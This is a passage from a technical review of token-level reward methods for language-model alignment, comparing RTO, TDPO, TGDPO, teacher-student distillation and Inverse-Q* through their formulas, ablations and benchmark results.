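All three signals are correct on average, but they differ in what a single response shows about the first token. With the score alone, three responses in four provide no information about it. Subtracting the average makes "ab" push it in the wrong direction, while using the exact change in value makes every response push it in the right direction.

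The gap widens in longer responses. Suppose that each token in a 200-token response adds an independent amount to the score, with the same variance for every token. The score then has 200 times the variance of a single token's amount, and averaging it down to the same precision takes about 200 times as many samples. Real rewards are not this independent, but an unbiasedness theorem doesn't account for this kind of increase in the number of samples needed.

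He and colleagues are aware of this. In their second theorem, they derive a near-optimal weight, which is the expected score after the token minus the expected score before it. This is again the change in value, so they expect PPO with a good critic to do better than methods that use one baseline for the whole response. The theorem doesn't fully cover PPO as people run it, because of the critic's bias at low $\lambda$.

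They propose an algorithm, TRePO, that estimates these expected scores by sampling fresh completions from selected positions and interpolating for the positions in between. They report no experiments with TRePO, but it closely resembles VinePPO, which beat PPO on mathematics using only a reward for the final answer. That result fits their view that a response-level reward is enough if the value estimates are good.

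Their paper also raises the question of what causes any gain reported from token rewards. A DPO-derived reward assigns credit to particular tokens, but the sum of those rewards also provides a second score for the whole response. The gain could therefore come from the placement of credit or from a better overall score. He and colleagues think their theory supports the better overall score, but say experiments are needed to settle the question. A direct test would add the sum of the token rewards to the last token and change nothing else. If the gain remained, the placement of credit was not responsible for it.

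### Outcome and process supervision

Research on reasoning has a parallel debate about labels for individual steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as showing the learner every step of a solution and the final result, but no label for whether any step was correct. Process supervision adds a label for each step. Labeling every tenth step would fall between the two.

Jia and colleagues ask how much more data a learner needs if it has only outcomes. Their method is to fit a reward function for single steps so that its sums match the observed totals, and then use the fitted rewards as if someone had measured them. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated total reward is at most of the order of

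$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any combination of state and action more often than the data do.

Researchers had expected a much worse result because matching totals seems to require data that cover whole attempts, and the coefficient for whole attempts can be exponentially larger than $C$. Errors in single steps might also cancel within the data but not under a new policy.

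The proof shows that large, varying errors early in an attempt can't reliably be cancelled by later ones. Many attempts pass through the same state, and what happens after that state doesn't depend on how an attempt reached it. If the errors before the state varied a lot, the errors after it couldn't offset them all, and some totals would be wrong. So if the errors in the totals are small, the error accumulated before the state must be nearly the same across attempts. Jia and colleagues conclude that process supervision has no significant statistical advantage, up to polynomial factors in $H$, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

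The result assumes that the data come from a fixed policy, the true reward is among the candidates, and coverage is good, which limits what it implies for RLHF. The polynomial factor can also be large. For a given error, the amount of data that is sufficient under the bound grows in proportion to $H^3$, which is 8 million for 200 steps, though Jia and colleagues don't claim that this much is necessary.

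When the labels are preferences instead of numerical totals, the bound on the error is multiplied by another factor, which is exponential in the range of the scores. A response that leads by 5 points wins 99.3% of comparisons and one that leads by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two leads apart takes many labels.

The most damaging limit for text, which the paper acknowledges, is that a language model's state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last state contains the whole response, so covering that state means covering the whole response. $C$ then becomes the coefficient for whole attempts, and the exponential improvement is lost. For example, if a policy makes each token of a particular 200-token response just 10% more likely than the data policy does, that response becomes about 190 million times more likely. Outcome and process supervision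 may still be equal by this measure, but only because the guarantees for both are poor.

The result doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues' proposition either. If the data consist of random text, the coverage coefficient for one particular response is $A^H$, the same number the proposition gives for learning from scores.

The comparison changes again when the learner gathers its own data, as PPO does. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when some fixed distribution of data could cover every policy under consideration, and they extend the result to preferences. But they also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ features through a simple curve, where learning from outcomes alone takes a number of samples that grows exponentially in $d$. With a reward at each step,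 a number proportional to $d^2$ is enough. So rewards for single steps, if someone can observe them, sometimes greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm also has to learn the reward and the values together. They show that a learner that first fits a reward model to the outcomes and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model. Standard RLHF fits its reward model first and then freezes it.

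## Reinforced Token Optimization: PPO with a reward for every token

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) runs ordinary PPO but gives every token a reward computed from a DPO-trained model. The reward is the log-ratio from the previous section, with the DPO model in place of the unknown optimal policy. Zhong and colleagues introduced RTO in 2024 and published it at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025. They report that it clearly outperforms PPO on chat benchmarks. Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are more informative than that result because they separate the effect of where the reward is placed from the effect of its total size.

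### The algorithm

RTO first learns two models from the preference data. One is a DPO model, $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$. The other is an ordinary reward model that scores whole responses, and it can be much smaller than the policy. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts from the preference data, without the responses that came with them.
2. Have the current policy write a response to each prompt.
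3. Run the DPO model and the reference model over each response to get their probabilities for every token, and run the reward model to get one score.
4. Combine these numbers into a reward for each token and make a PPO update.

With $s_t$ for the text so far and $\pi$ for the current policy, the reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}+\begin{cases}\beta_3\,r(x,y)& t=T\\ 0& t<T\end{cases}$$

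Setting $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_3=1$ gives the usual PPO reward. The coefficient $\beta_1$ weights the reward from the DPO model, and Zhong and colleagues keep it small, at 0.05, so that this term doesn't dominate. The KL penalty has the weight $\beta_2=0.01$, the same as in their PPO baseline. They set $\beta_3$ to 1, since only the ratios between the coefficients matter. They include the response-level score to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short.

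Suppose the DPO model gives a token a probability of 0.4, the reference model 0.2 and the current policy 0.3. The DPO term adds $0.05\log 2=0.035$ to the token's reward and the KL penalty subtracts $0.01\log 1.5=0.004$, so the reward is about 0.031.

The ratio of $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$ determines what the policy is aiming for. Summing the rewards over a response and solving the KL-penalised problem as in the derivation of DPO gives the best policy:

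$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}e^{\beta_3 r(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

If the two coefficients were equal and there were no response-level score, the best policy would be the DPO model itself, and RTO would only use extra computation to reproduce it. With coefficients of 0.05 and 0.01, the exponent is 5. If DPO doubled the probability of one response and left another unchanged, the best policy would make the first 32 times as likely relative to the second, even without the response-level score. PPO won't reach that policy in a single pass over the data, but the reward pushes it toward the DPO model and well past it.

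RTO doesn't necessarily need more computing resources than PPO. The PPO baseline holds four 8-billion-parameter models in memory (policy, reference, reward model and critic) and trains two of them. RTO holds three models of that size, plus a reward model and a critic of 1 billion parameters each. In total, RTO holds 26 billion parameters and trains 9 billion of them, compared with 32 billion and 16 billion for PPO. Zhong and colleagues describe the overall resource requirements as comparable.

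### Results on chat benchmarks

Every method in the main experiment started from the same open model, a Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses rated by an AI model, though Zhong and colleagues call the ratings human feedback. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use a strong language model to compare each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Because language-model judges favour long and heavily formatted answers, AlpacaEval 2 has a version that corrects for length and Arena-Hard has one that corrects for style.

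| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 8.58 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 12.23 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| R-DPO | 18.34 | 12.03 | 14.2 | 14.1 |
| TDPO | 20.13 | 11.97 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 20.20 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 12.89 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |

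R-DPO adds a length correction to DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. TDPO, or token-level DPO, is covered below.

RTO leads PPO by 7.5 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 on the style-controlled Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 27% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. RTO's lead over PPO is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Its 1.5-point lead over SimPO on that benchmark could be, although RTO also leads SimPO by 5.8 points on Arena-Hard. The table gives one number per method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. PPO uses a reward model and a critic of 8 billion parameters each, yet it finishes 6 points behind SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO uses neither. A stronger PPO run might have narrowed the gap to RTO.

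Zhong and colleagues also trained RTO and PPO on fractions of the data. RTO matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 performance with about one eighth of the samples and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early. They connect this to their theoretical result that token rewards shorten the search for the best response, but that result assumes exact token rewards, which RTO doesn't have.

The one-eighth figure is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the DPO model was trained on only an eighth of the preference pairs too. If it was trained on all of them, RTO reduced the number of prompts needed for reinforcement learning but not the amount of annotation. PPO's level was also a fairly low target, only 2 points above that of the DPO model whose judgements RTO uses from the first step.

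Using less data doesn't necessarily mean using less computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) found that, on mathematics, GRPO with a reward for each reasoning step outperformed plain GRPO after the same number of updates. But with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, it ended 14.3 percentage points behind when both had generated the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points behind when both had trained for the same time. The step-level reward takes more computation because it scores each step by sampling continuations from it. RTO needs only the DPO training and one pass of the DPO model over each response, so its penalty should be much smaller, though Zhong and colleagues compared methods at equal data rather than equal computation.

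### What the ablations separate

A DPO-derived reward might help only because its sum is a better score for the whole response. Zhong and colleagues tested this by moving the whole sum to the last token. They also tested an intermediate version that adds up the rewards within each sentence and gives the total at the sentence's end.

| Placement of the same total reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw |
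|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each token (RTO) | 27.00 | 22.45 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.17 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| All on the last token | 21.09 | 13.06 | 13.1 | 12.1 |

Most of the gain disappears when the whole reward is placed on the last token. The result is within 2 points of PPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 3 points worse on Arena-Hard, so a better total score doesn't explain RTO's success. Some of the raw difference seems to come from length, because the gap between the top and bottom rows on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.9 after the length correction. Sentence-level placement recovers about 80% of the difference on the style-controlled Arena-Hard but only 45% on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, so the benefit of going from sentences to tokens is less certain than the benefit of giving reward before the end of the response.

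Another ablation keeps the token rewards but removes their effect on the total reward. It gives each token its DPO log-ratio reward as before, then subtracts the sum of these rewards from the reward at the last token. Apart from the KL penalty, the total is then the reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping in the strict sense. The potential of a partial response is $\beta_1$ times its log-ratio, and the subtraction brings it back to zero at the end. The best policy is therefore the same as for ordinary PPO with that reward model.

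This version scored 27.52 on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, slightly above full RTO, but 0.8 to 1.5 points below it on the other three measures. The DPO model's total score adds little or nothing, and nearly all of the model's contribution comes from giving PPO feedback earlier in the response.

The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results fit into a two-by-two table with one empty cell:

| Total reward for a response | Spread over the tokens | All on the last token |
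|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score plus DPO score | 27.00 | 21.09 |
| Reward model's score alone | 27.52 | not reported |

The comparison doesn't include plain PPO with the 1-billion-parameter reward model. Zhong and colleagues' PPO baseline, which scored 19.47, used a reward model and a critic of 8 billion parameters each. The large reward model was trained from the policy's starting model, and the small one from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences. The policy's learning rate also differed ($8\times10^{-7}$ for PPO and $5\times10^{-7}$ for RTO). RTO's 7.5-point lead over PPO therefore combines the effect of token rewards with those of several other changes.

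The comparisons within the table don't have this problem, since all three runs appear to share the small reward model and critic. They also make it unlikely that the small models caused RTO's lead, because the run with everything on the last token used the same models and did about as well as PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and worse on Arena-Hard. That isn't conclusive, because its total reward included the DPO score, which might have done harm when given all at once. It is also unclear from the paper whether the KL penalties were moved to the last token too. One more training run, for the missing cell, would settle the question.

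### Why the placement matters

According to the shaping argument in the previous section, moving a fixed total reward around within a response makes no difference to PPO if the critic is accurate. The 5.9-point gap between the two placements is therefore a sign of critic error. This fits the measurements on mathematics, where critics often missed the step at which a solution went wrong. RTO's critic was also the smaller one, although Shan and colleagues found that size made little difference to a critic's accuracy.

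The setting of $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO's advantage estimate relies on the critic, probably magnified the effect. All of the chat runs used $\lambda=0.95$. If the critic's prediction is flat, a token $k$ positions before the end receives the final prediction error multiplied by $0.95^k$, which is 28% for $k=25$, 8% for $k=50$ and 0.6% for $k=100$. Responses in this experiment could run to 1,024 tokens, so most tokens would get almost no signal from a score on the last token unless the critic passed the information back. A reward at the end of each sentence is close enough to that sentence's tokens that much of it survives the decay, and a reward on the token itself doesn't decay. The decay alone would rank the reward schemes in the same order as the ablation did.

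The experiment therefore doesn't establish how well the DPO model identifies good and bad tokens. Any reward that arrived early and roughly tracked the response's quality might have done nearly as well. At $\lambda=1$ the final score reaches every token undiminished, and Kazemnejad and colleagues found that value best for PPO on mathematics. If RTO still beat PPO by several points at $\lambda=1$, there would be a much stronger case for its token-by-token judgements.

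A smaller experiment on summarising Reddit posts agrees with the ablations, at least on learning speed. Zhong and colleagues used Pythia 2.8B and appear to have left out the separate reward model. After one pass over the data, the policy rewarded on each token had raised its total score from the DPO model to about 0.4. The policy that received the same total as a single reward on the last token was at about −0.2, although it was trained to increase that total. The token rewards made optimisation more effective, regardless of how well the score measures summary quality.

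The win rates from this experiment are weak evidence against PPO. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67% of the time and to DPO's 61% of the time, but each figure comes from 100 comparisons, so the standard error is about 5 points. Something also evidently went wrong in the PPO run, because the trained model won only 41% of comparisons with the model it started from.

### Token-level terms inside DPO

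Researchers have also tried to add token-level terms to DPO, which avoids PPO altogether. The obstacle is the normalising constant $Z$, which cancels in ordinary DPO because it depends only on the prompt. If each token is a separate choice, every partial response has its own constant. Two responses contain different partial responses, so the constants no longer cancel.

TDPO, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns these constants into an extra KL term. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, give its loss for one pair as $-\log\sigma(u-\delta)$, where $u$ is the usual DPO margin between the preferred response $y^w$ and the rejected one $y^l$, and

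$$\delta=\beta D(x,y^l)-\beta D(x,y^w),\qquad D(x,y)=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

At each position, $D$ compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, whereas DPO's log-ratio uses only the probabilities of the token in the response. Training on this loss favours staying close to the reference model along the rejected response. TDPO controls drift token by token but doesn't score any token as good or bad, so it doesn't test token-level credit.

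In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, TDPO beat DPO by 2.7 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, tied with it on the style-controlled Arena-Hard, and scored slightly lower on the raw versions of both. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, TDPO always scored within 1.5 points of DPO on both benchmarks. But in most of those tests they multiplied the extra KL term by 0.01, compared with 0.2 in Zhong and colleagues' runs, which made their version of TDPO close to DPO.

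TGDPO, Zhu and colleagues' own method, does use token rewards. It first trains a DPO model, takes its log-ratio $\hat r_t=\hat\beta\log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward for each token, and then trains a new policy with a DPO loss that weights the tokens differently:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t}\beta\,(1+\alpha\hat r_t^{\,w})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\sum_{t}\beta\,(1-\alpha\hat r_t^{\,l})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)$$

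A token with a positive reward counts for more in the preferred response and for less in the rejected one. With $\alpha=0$, the method is DPO. To build the training pairs, each model generated five responses per prompt, and a separate ranking model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and the worst. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in that order.

| Starting model and ranking model | DPO | TDPO | TGDPO |
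|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 41.7 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 30.2 | 43.9 / 34.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 36.2 | 41.3 / 36.7 | 42.5 / 40.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 23.2 | 30.3 / 23.1 | 35.8 / 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 26.4 | 41.5 / 27.0 | 43.0 / 30.7 |

TGDPO beats DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.7 to 6.2 points. When Zhu and colleagues trained each method for longer, until its loss stopped falling, TGDPO stayed at 43.9 on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO dropped from 41.7 to 30.7 and SimPO from 39.8 to 4.6.

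The size of these gains is hard to explain from the formula. In the first row of the table, Zhu and colleagues used $\hat\beta=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$. With these settings, a token that the DPO model makes twice as likely as the reference model does gets a reward of 0.007 and a weight of 1.0035. With weights so close to 1, the loss is almost the same as DPO's with the same $\beta$ of 0.1. Yet DPO with that $\beta$ scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, 9 points below TGDPO. Perhaps the code scales the rewards differently from the paper, or other settings differed between the runs. Until the cause is known, the result only weakly supports token-level guidance.

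The derivation also has a gap, because TGDPO drops normalising constants that can change which policy is optimal. The justification given is that adding a fixed number inside $\sigma$ doesn't change which policy maximises it. This is true for a single pair, but training averages over many pairs, and a different constant for each pair changes how much each one influences the policy. Zhu and colleagues use the same reasoning to recover R-DPO from DPO by adding a length term, but R-DPO includes that term because it changes the trained policy. TGDPO may still be a good loss, but its justification has to come from experiments.

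Zhu and colleagues provide a partial outside check on RTO's baselines, though they ran neither PPO nor RTO. They used the same Llama 3 8B starting model and UltraFeedback data as RTO, but a different judge and sampling temperature. SimPO again scored well ahead on AlpacaEval 2, with 16.4 against 11.0 for TDPO and 9.9 for DPO. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) adopts RTO's reward formula and gives difficult segments of a response more influence on the PPO update. Adopting the reward doesn't independently replicate RTO's win over PPO, and all the figures given here for that win come from the team that designed RTO.

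### When teacher and policy share their start and data

RTO's DPO model and its policy start from the same model and rely on the same preference data, so it isn't obvious why the policy should learn anything from the DPO model's token rewards that DPO hadn't already learned. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) examined a similar situation in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers.

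The procedure has two stages. In the first, the original model writes 16 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, and a copy of it, the teacher, trains on this fixed batch for far more steps than usual. The most successful teachers were trained with a loss much like DPO's, which fits the summed log-ratio of a solution to whether its answer was correct. In the second stage, another copy of the original model, the student, trains on the same solutions with PPO's clipped objective. The advantage of each token is $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$, rescaled, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the original model, and the student gets no other reward.

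Whether the student could outscore its teacher depended on the $\beta$ used to train the teacher. A smaller $\beta$ lets the teacher move further from the original model. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model, on one mathematics contest.

| Teacher's $\beta$ | Original model | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.0 | 61.0 | 65.1 |
| 0.001 | 56.0 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The student improved on the cautious teacher by 4 points but not on the fully trained one. Chen, Wang and Yan conclude that the cautious teacher had not used all the information in the data. They also used this contest to choose their settings, which tends to inflate all the scores. Averaged over five contests, the student of the fully trained teacher was ahead by a negligible 0.4 points.

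A further test shows how a student can surpass its teacher. When the reward was $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$, which shrinks to zero as the student $\pi_\theta$ approaches the teacher, the student stopped at 61.2, level with the cautious teacher. With the original model in the denominator, the reward doesn't depend on how far the student has moved, so it keeps pushing the student in the teacher's direction. In RTO's notation, the shrinking reward corresponds to $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and the fixed one to $\beta_2=0$. RTO uses $\beta_1/\beta_2=5$, which lies between them, so it can also overshoot its teacher.

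The more dependable benefit was that the student drifted less from the original model. The original model averaged 67.9 on three contests. One teacher averaged 73.8 at a KL divergence of 0.041, and its student averaged 71.1 at 0.010. The student's smaller drift left room for further training. A new teacher trained on fresh solutions reached 75.6 when it started from the student and 74.0 when it started from the first teacher.

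The student could improve even with a poor teacher. One training loss damaged the teacher so badly that its average over five contests fell from 68.5 to 36.4, yet its student rose to 71.1. The token reward was the log-ratio between the damaged teacher and an earlier checkpoint from the same run. The student learns from the difference between the two models, which can be informative even when both are poor. But the choice of checkpoint matters a lot. On a coding benchmark where the original model scored 56.1, changing only the learning rate that produced the earlier checkpoint moved the student's score from 40.2 to 63.7.

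These findings bear mainly on RTO's lead over DPO, which was 9.6 points on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Zhong and colleagues trained their DPO model with $\beta=0.1$, which may have been too high. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.8 to 41.7. A lower $\beta$ might therefore have closed part of the gap between DPO and RTO. But unlike the student on mathematics, RTO's policy writes new responses throughout training, and the DPO model and the reward model score them, so the policy gets feedback on text that isn't in the preference data.

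## Inverse-Q*: token-level training without a reward model or preference pairs

RTO's token rewards come from a DPO model, which has to be trained on preference pairs before reinforcement learning can start. Inverse-Q* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2024) skips this step. It computes a target for each token by running one language model with and without a short list of principles in its prompt, then trains the policy to match those targets on the policy's own responses, without a reward model or a critic. In the EMNLP version, Xia and colleagues claim that the method matches and potentially exceeds PPO in convergence speed and in how well responses fit human preferences.

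### A target made from two prompts

Let $\pi_w$ be the original model with the principles in its prompt, and $\pi_l$ the same model without them. The target, which stands in for the unknown optimal policy, is

$$\hat\pi(y_t\mid s_t)=\frac{\pi_w(y_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\;\pi_l(y_t\mid s_t)^{1-\alpha}}{\sum_{y}\pi_w(y\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\;\pi_l(y\mid s_t)^{1-\alpha}}$$

The target is the unprompted model when $\alpha=0$ and the prompted model when $\alpha=1$. Xia and colleagues use values from 1.2 to 1.5, so if the principles make a token more likely, the target raises its probability further than the prompted model does.

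The principles are a one-paragraph instruction to the model to avoid factual errors, stay on topic, add background information, decline requests that raise security concerns and explain why, and keep trying if an earlier answer didn't solve the user's problem.

Researchers had already used prompts as a source of training signal. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. This is the $\alpha=1$ case, except that the training text came from a large fixed corpus instead of the policy's own responses. In *RLCD* (2023), Yang, Klein and colleagues had a model write one response under a good prompt and one under a bad prompt, then used the two as a preference pair for ordinary RLHF.

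*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) uses an example to show why a prompt can carry information about single tokens. A user writes "I hate my teacher", and the reply so far is "That is". Telling the model to behave ethically should make "not" more likely as the next token, while telling it that anything is allowed should make "good" more likely. Inverse-Q* compares a good prompt with no prompt, but the same reasoning applies. The probabilities below are invented, and all other tokens are grouped as one.

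| Next token | Unprompted | Prompted | Target, $\alpha=1.4$ | $\log(\hat\pi/\pi_\theta)$ at the start | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.581 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| "good" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.072 | −1.02 | 1.05 |
| anything else | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.347 | −0.37 | 0.13 |

For "not", the numerator is $0.5^{1.4}\times0.3^{-0.4}=0.613$. The three numerators sum to 1.055, so the target probability is 0.581. The policy $\pi_\theta$ starts as the unprompted model, which explains the fifth column.

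### What the squared loss does

In each round the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the loss adds up the squared gaps for the tokens it wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t}\left(\log\frac{\hat\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

If the policy generated "not", the loss is 0.44 and a gradient step raises that token's log-probability. If it generated "good", the loss is 1.05 and the step lowers it. The gradient with respect to the token's log-probability is twice the log-ratio in size, so it shrinks as the policy approaches the target.

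The log-ratio therefore takes the place of PPO's advantage. Averaged over the tokens the policy might write at a given position, the gradient is twice the gradient of the KL divergence from the target to the policy, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. Inverse-Q* is thus a form of on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the text and a teacher's probabilities correct it token by token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, note that such methods usually drop part of the gradient. A token's full weight would include the log-ratios of all later tokens, since an early choice affects which later positions the student reaches. Dropping these later terms does no harm if the student can match the teacher everywhere, because every log-ratio is then zero.

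The method needs no critic because a token's update depends only on the target at that position, so nothing has to predict future reward. In the main experiments, training uses two models, the policy and a frozen copy of the original model, instead of PPO's usual four. The frozen copy is run once with the principles and once without.

### Does the argument hold?

Xia and colleagues justify the method with a lemma. They assume a policy $\pi_a$ with a higher value than $\pi_b$, where value means expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, or randomness. The lemma then asserts that the following policy also beats $\pi_b$ for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

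$$\pi_\theta=(1-\delta)\,\pi_b+\delta\,(\pi_b-\pi_a)$$

The printed formula can't be right, because it simplifies to $\pi_b-\delta\pi_a$, whose probabilities sum to $1-\delta$ instead of 1. With $\delta=0.5$, a response that has probability 0.1 under $\pi_b$ and 0.4 under $\pi_a$ would get a probability of −0.1. It also moves the result away from the better policy.

Replacing $(\pi_b-\pi_a)$ with $\pi_a$ corrects the formula to $(1-\delta)\pi_b+\delta\pi_a$, which is a proper mixture. The printed proof works for this version. Expected reward rises in proportion to $\delta$, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the two entropies. The error is probably a slip in writing the formula.

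The repaired lemma has little bearing on the method, though, because it concerns mixtures of whole responses, where one coin flip selects the policy that generates the entire text. Suppose $\pi_a$ always outputs "a" and $\pi_b$ always outputs "b", whatever came before. The response "aa" earns 1, "bb" earns 0.9, and "ab" and "ba" earn nothing. Flipping a fair coin once per response earns 0.95 on average, which is better than $\pi_b$ alone, but flipping it at every token earns 0.475 on average.

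More importantly, the lemma assumes that the target is better than the starting model, which is the claim that needs support. The assumption is plausible when the target is the prompted model, since prompts do improve behaviour, but it is less obvious for a target that goes 40% further than any prompt did.

To extend the method from responses to tokens, Xia and colleagues also show that the summed log-ratio of a partial response, $\beta\sum\log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, equals its value under a soft average over all continuations. The derivation is correct and follows the log-ratio identity described earlier, but it works for any language model in place of $\hat\pi$, however bad. Every model is optimal for the reward that its own log-ratio defines, so the result shows that the token targets are consistent with each other but not that they are good.

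The target is also not quite the best policy for the reward that the prompt suggests. If the reward is $\alpha\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards $\pi_l$, the best policy at $\alpha=1$ is the prompted model. For an example at $\alpha=2$, suppose the prompt doesn't affect the first token, which is "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", the prompt shifts the next token from 50/50 to 90/10, and after "b" it changes nothing. The best policy for whole responses starts with "a" 62% of the time, because more reward is available after "a". The target formula leaves the probability of "a" at 50% because it treats each position separately.

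### Where the preferences come from

Inverse-Q* trains "without preference data" in the narrow sense that no labelled comparison enters the loss. The training prompts come from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, in which each conversation has two competing final responses. Xia and colleagues keep the shared conversation and discard both responses.

The preferences come instead from the principles, in which a few researchers described what a good answer looks like. The model's earlier training determines how it interprets them. A prompt can draw on whatever the model learned about helpfulness and safety from other text, whereas RTO's token rewards are limited to what the comparisons contain. But if the model misunderstands the principles, there is no data from users or annotators to correct the training target.

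The target also favours text that is typical of the principles, whether or not it is good. A correct fact that the model would give with or without the prompt gets no credit. A stock phrase that the prompt raises from 2% to 20% probability gets a target probability of about 41% at $\alpha=1.4$. This is useful in the paper's one worked example, a question about putting Vicks balm on a baby, where the highest credit goes to phrases such as "is not safe for infants" and to the advice to consult a pediatrician. But training on the same contrast could also produce a model that recommends a professional far too often.

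Another experiment uses labelled pairs indirectly, through Zephyr-7B-beta, which other researchers trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Xia and colleagues replaced the prompted model with Zephyr-7B-beta and the unprompted one with its untuned predecessor, and started the policy from Zephyr-7B-beta. With $\alpha=1$ the policy would already equal the target, so training would change nothing. All of the signal comes from going beyond the DPO model, much as RTO's coefficients do. According to the chart's labels, the trained policy beat Zephyr-7B-beta in 58.0% of comparisons and lost 41.6%, though the caption names the untuned predecessor as the opponent. Against a prompted version it won 54.8% and lost 45.0%.

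### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used Zephyr-7B-SFT (the untuned predecessor) and two sizes of Vicuna v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2. Each model trained for 15 epochs of 500 samples at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. GPT-4-turbo then compared responses, shown in random order, to test prompts from the Anthropic dataset. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Inverse-Q*.

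| Opponent | Zephyr 7B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 / 5.6 / 37.4 | 61.6 / 9.0 / 29.4 | 60.6 / 7.4 / 32.0 |
| Prompted model | 53.2 / 8.2 / 38.6 | 52.9 / 5.9 / 41.2 | 51.6 / 5.8 / 42.6 |
| DPO | 55.8 / 6.6 / 37.6 | 51.0 / 7.6 / 41.4 | 50.4 / 8.0 / 41.6 |
| PPO | 49.6 / 3.8 / 46.6 | 49.5 / 7.1 / 43.4 | 53.4 / 9.0 / 37.6 |

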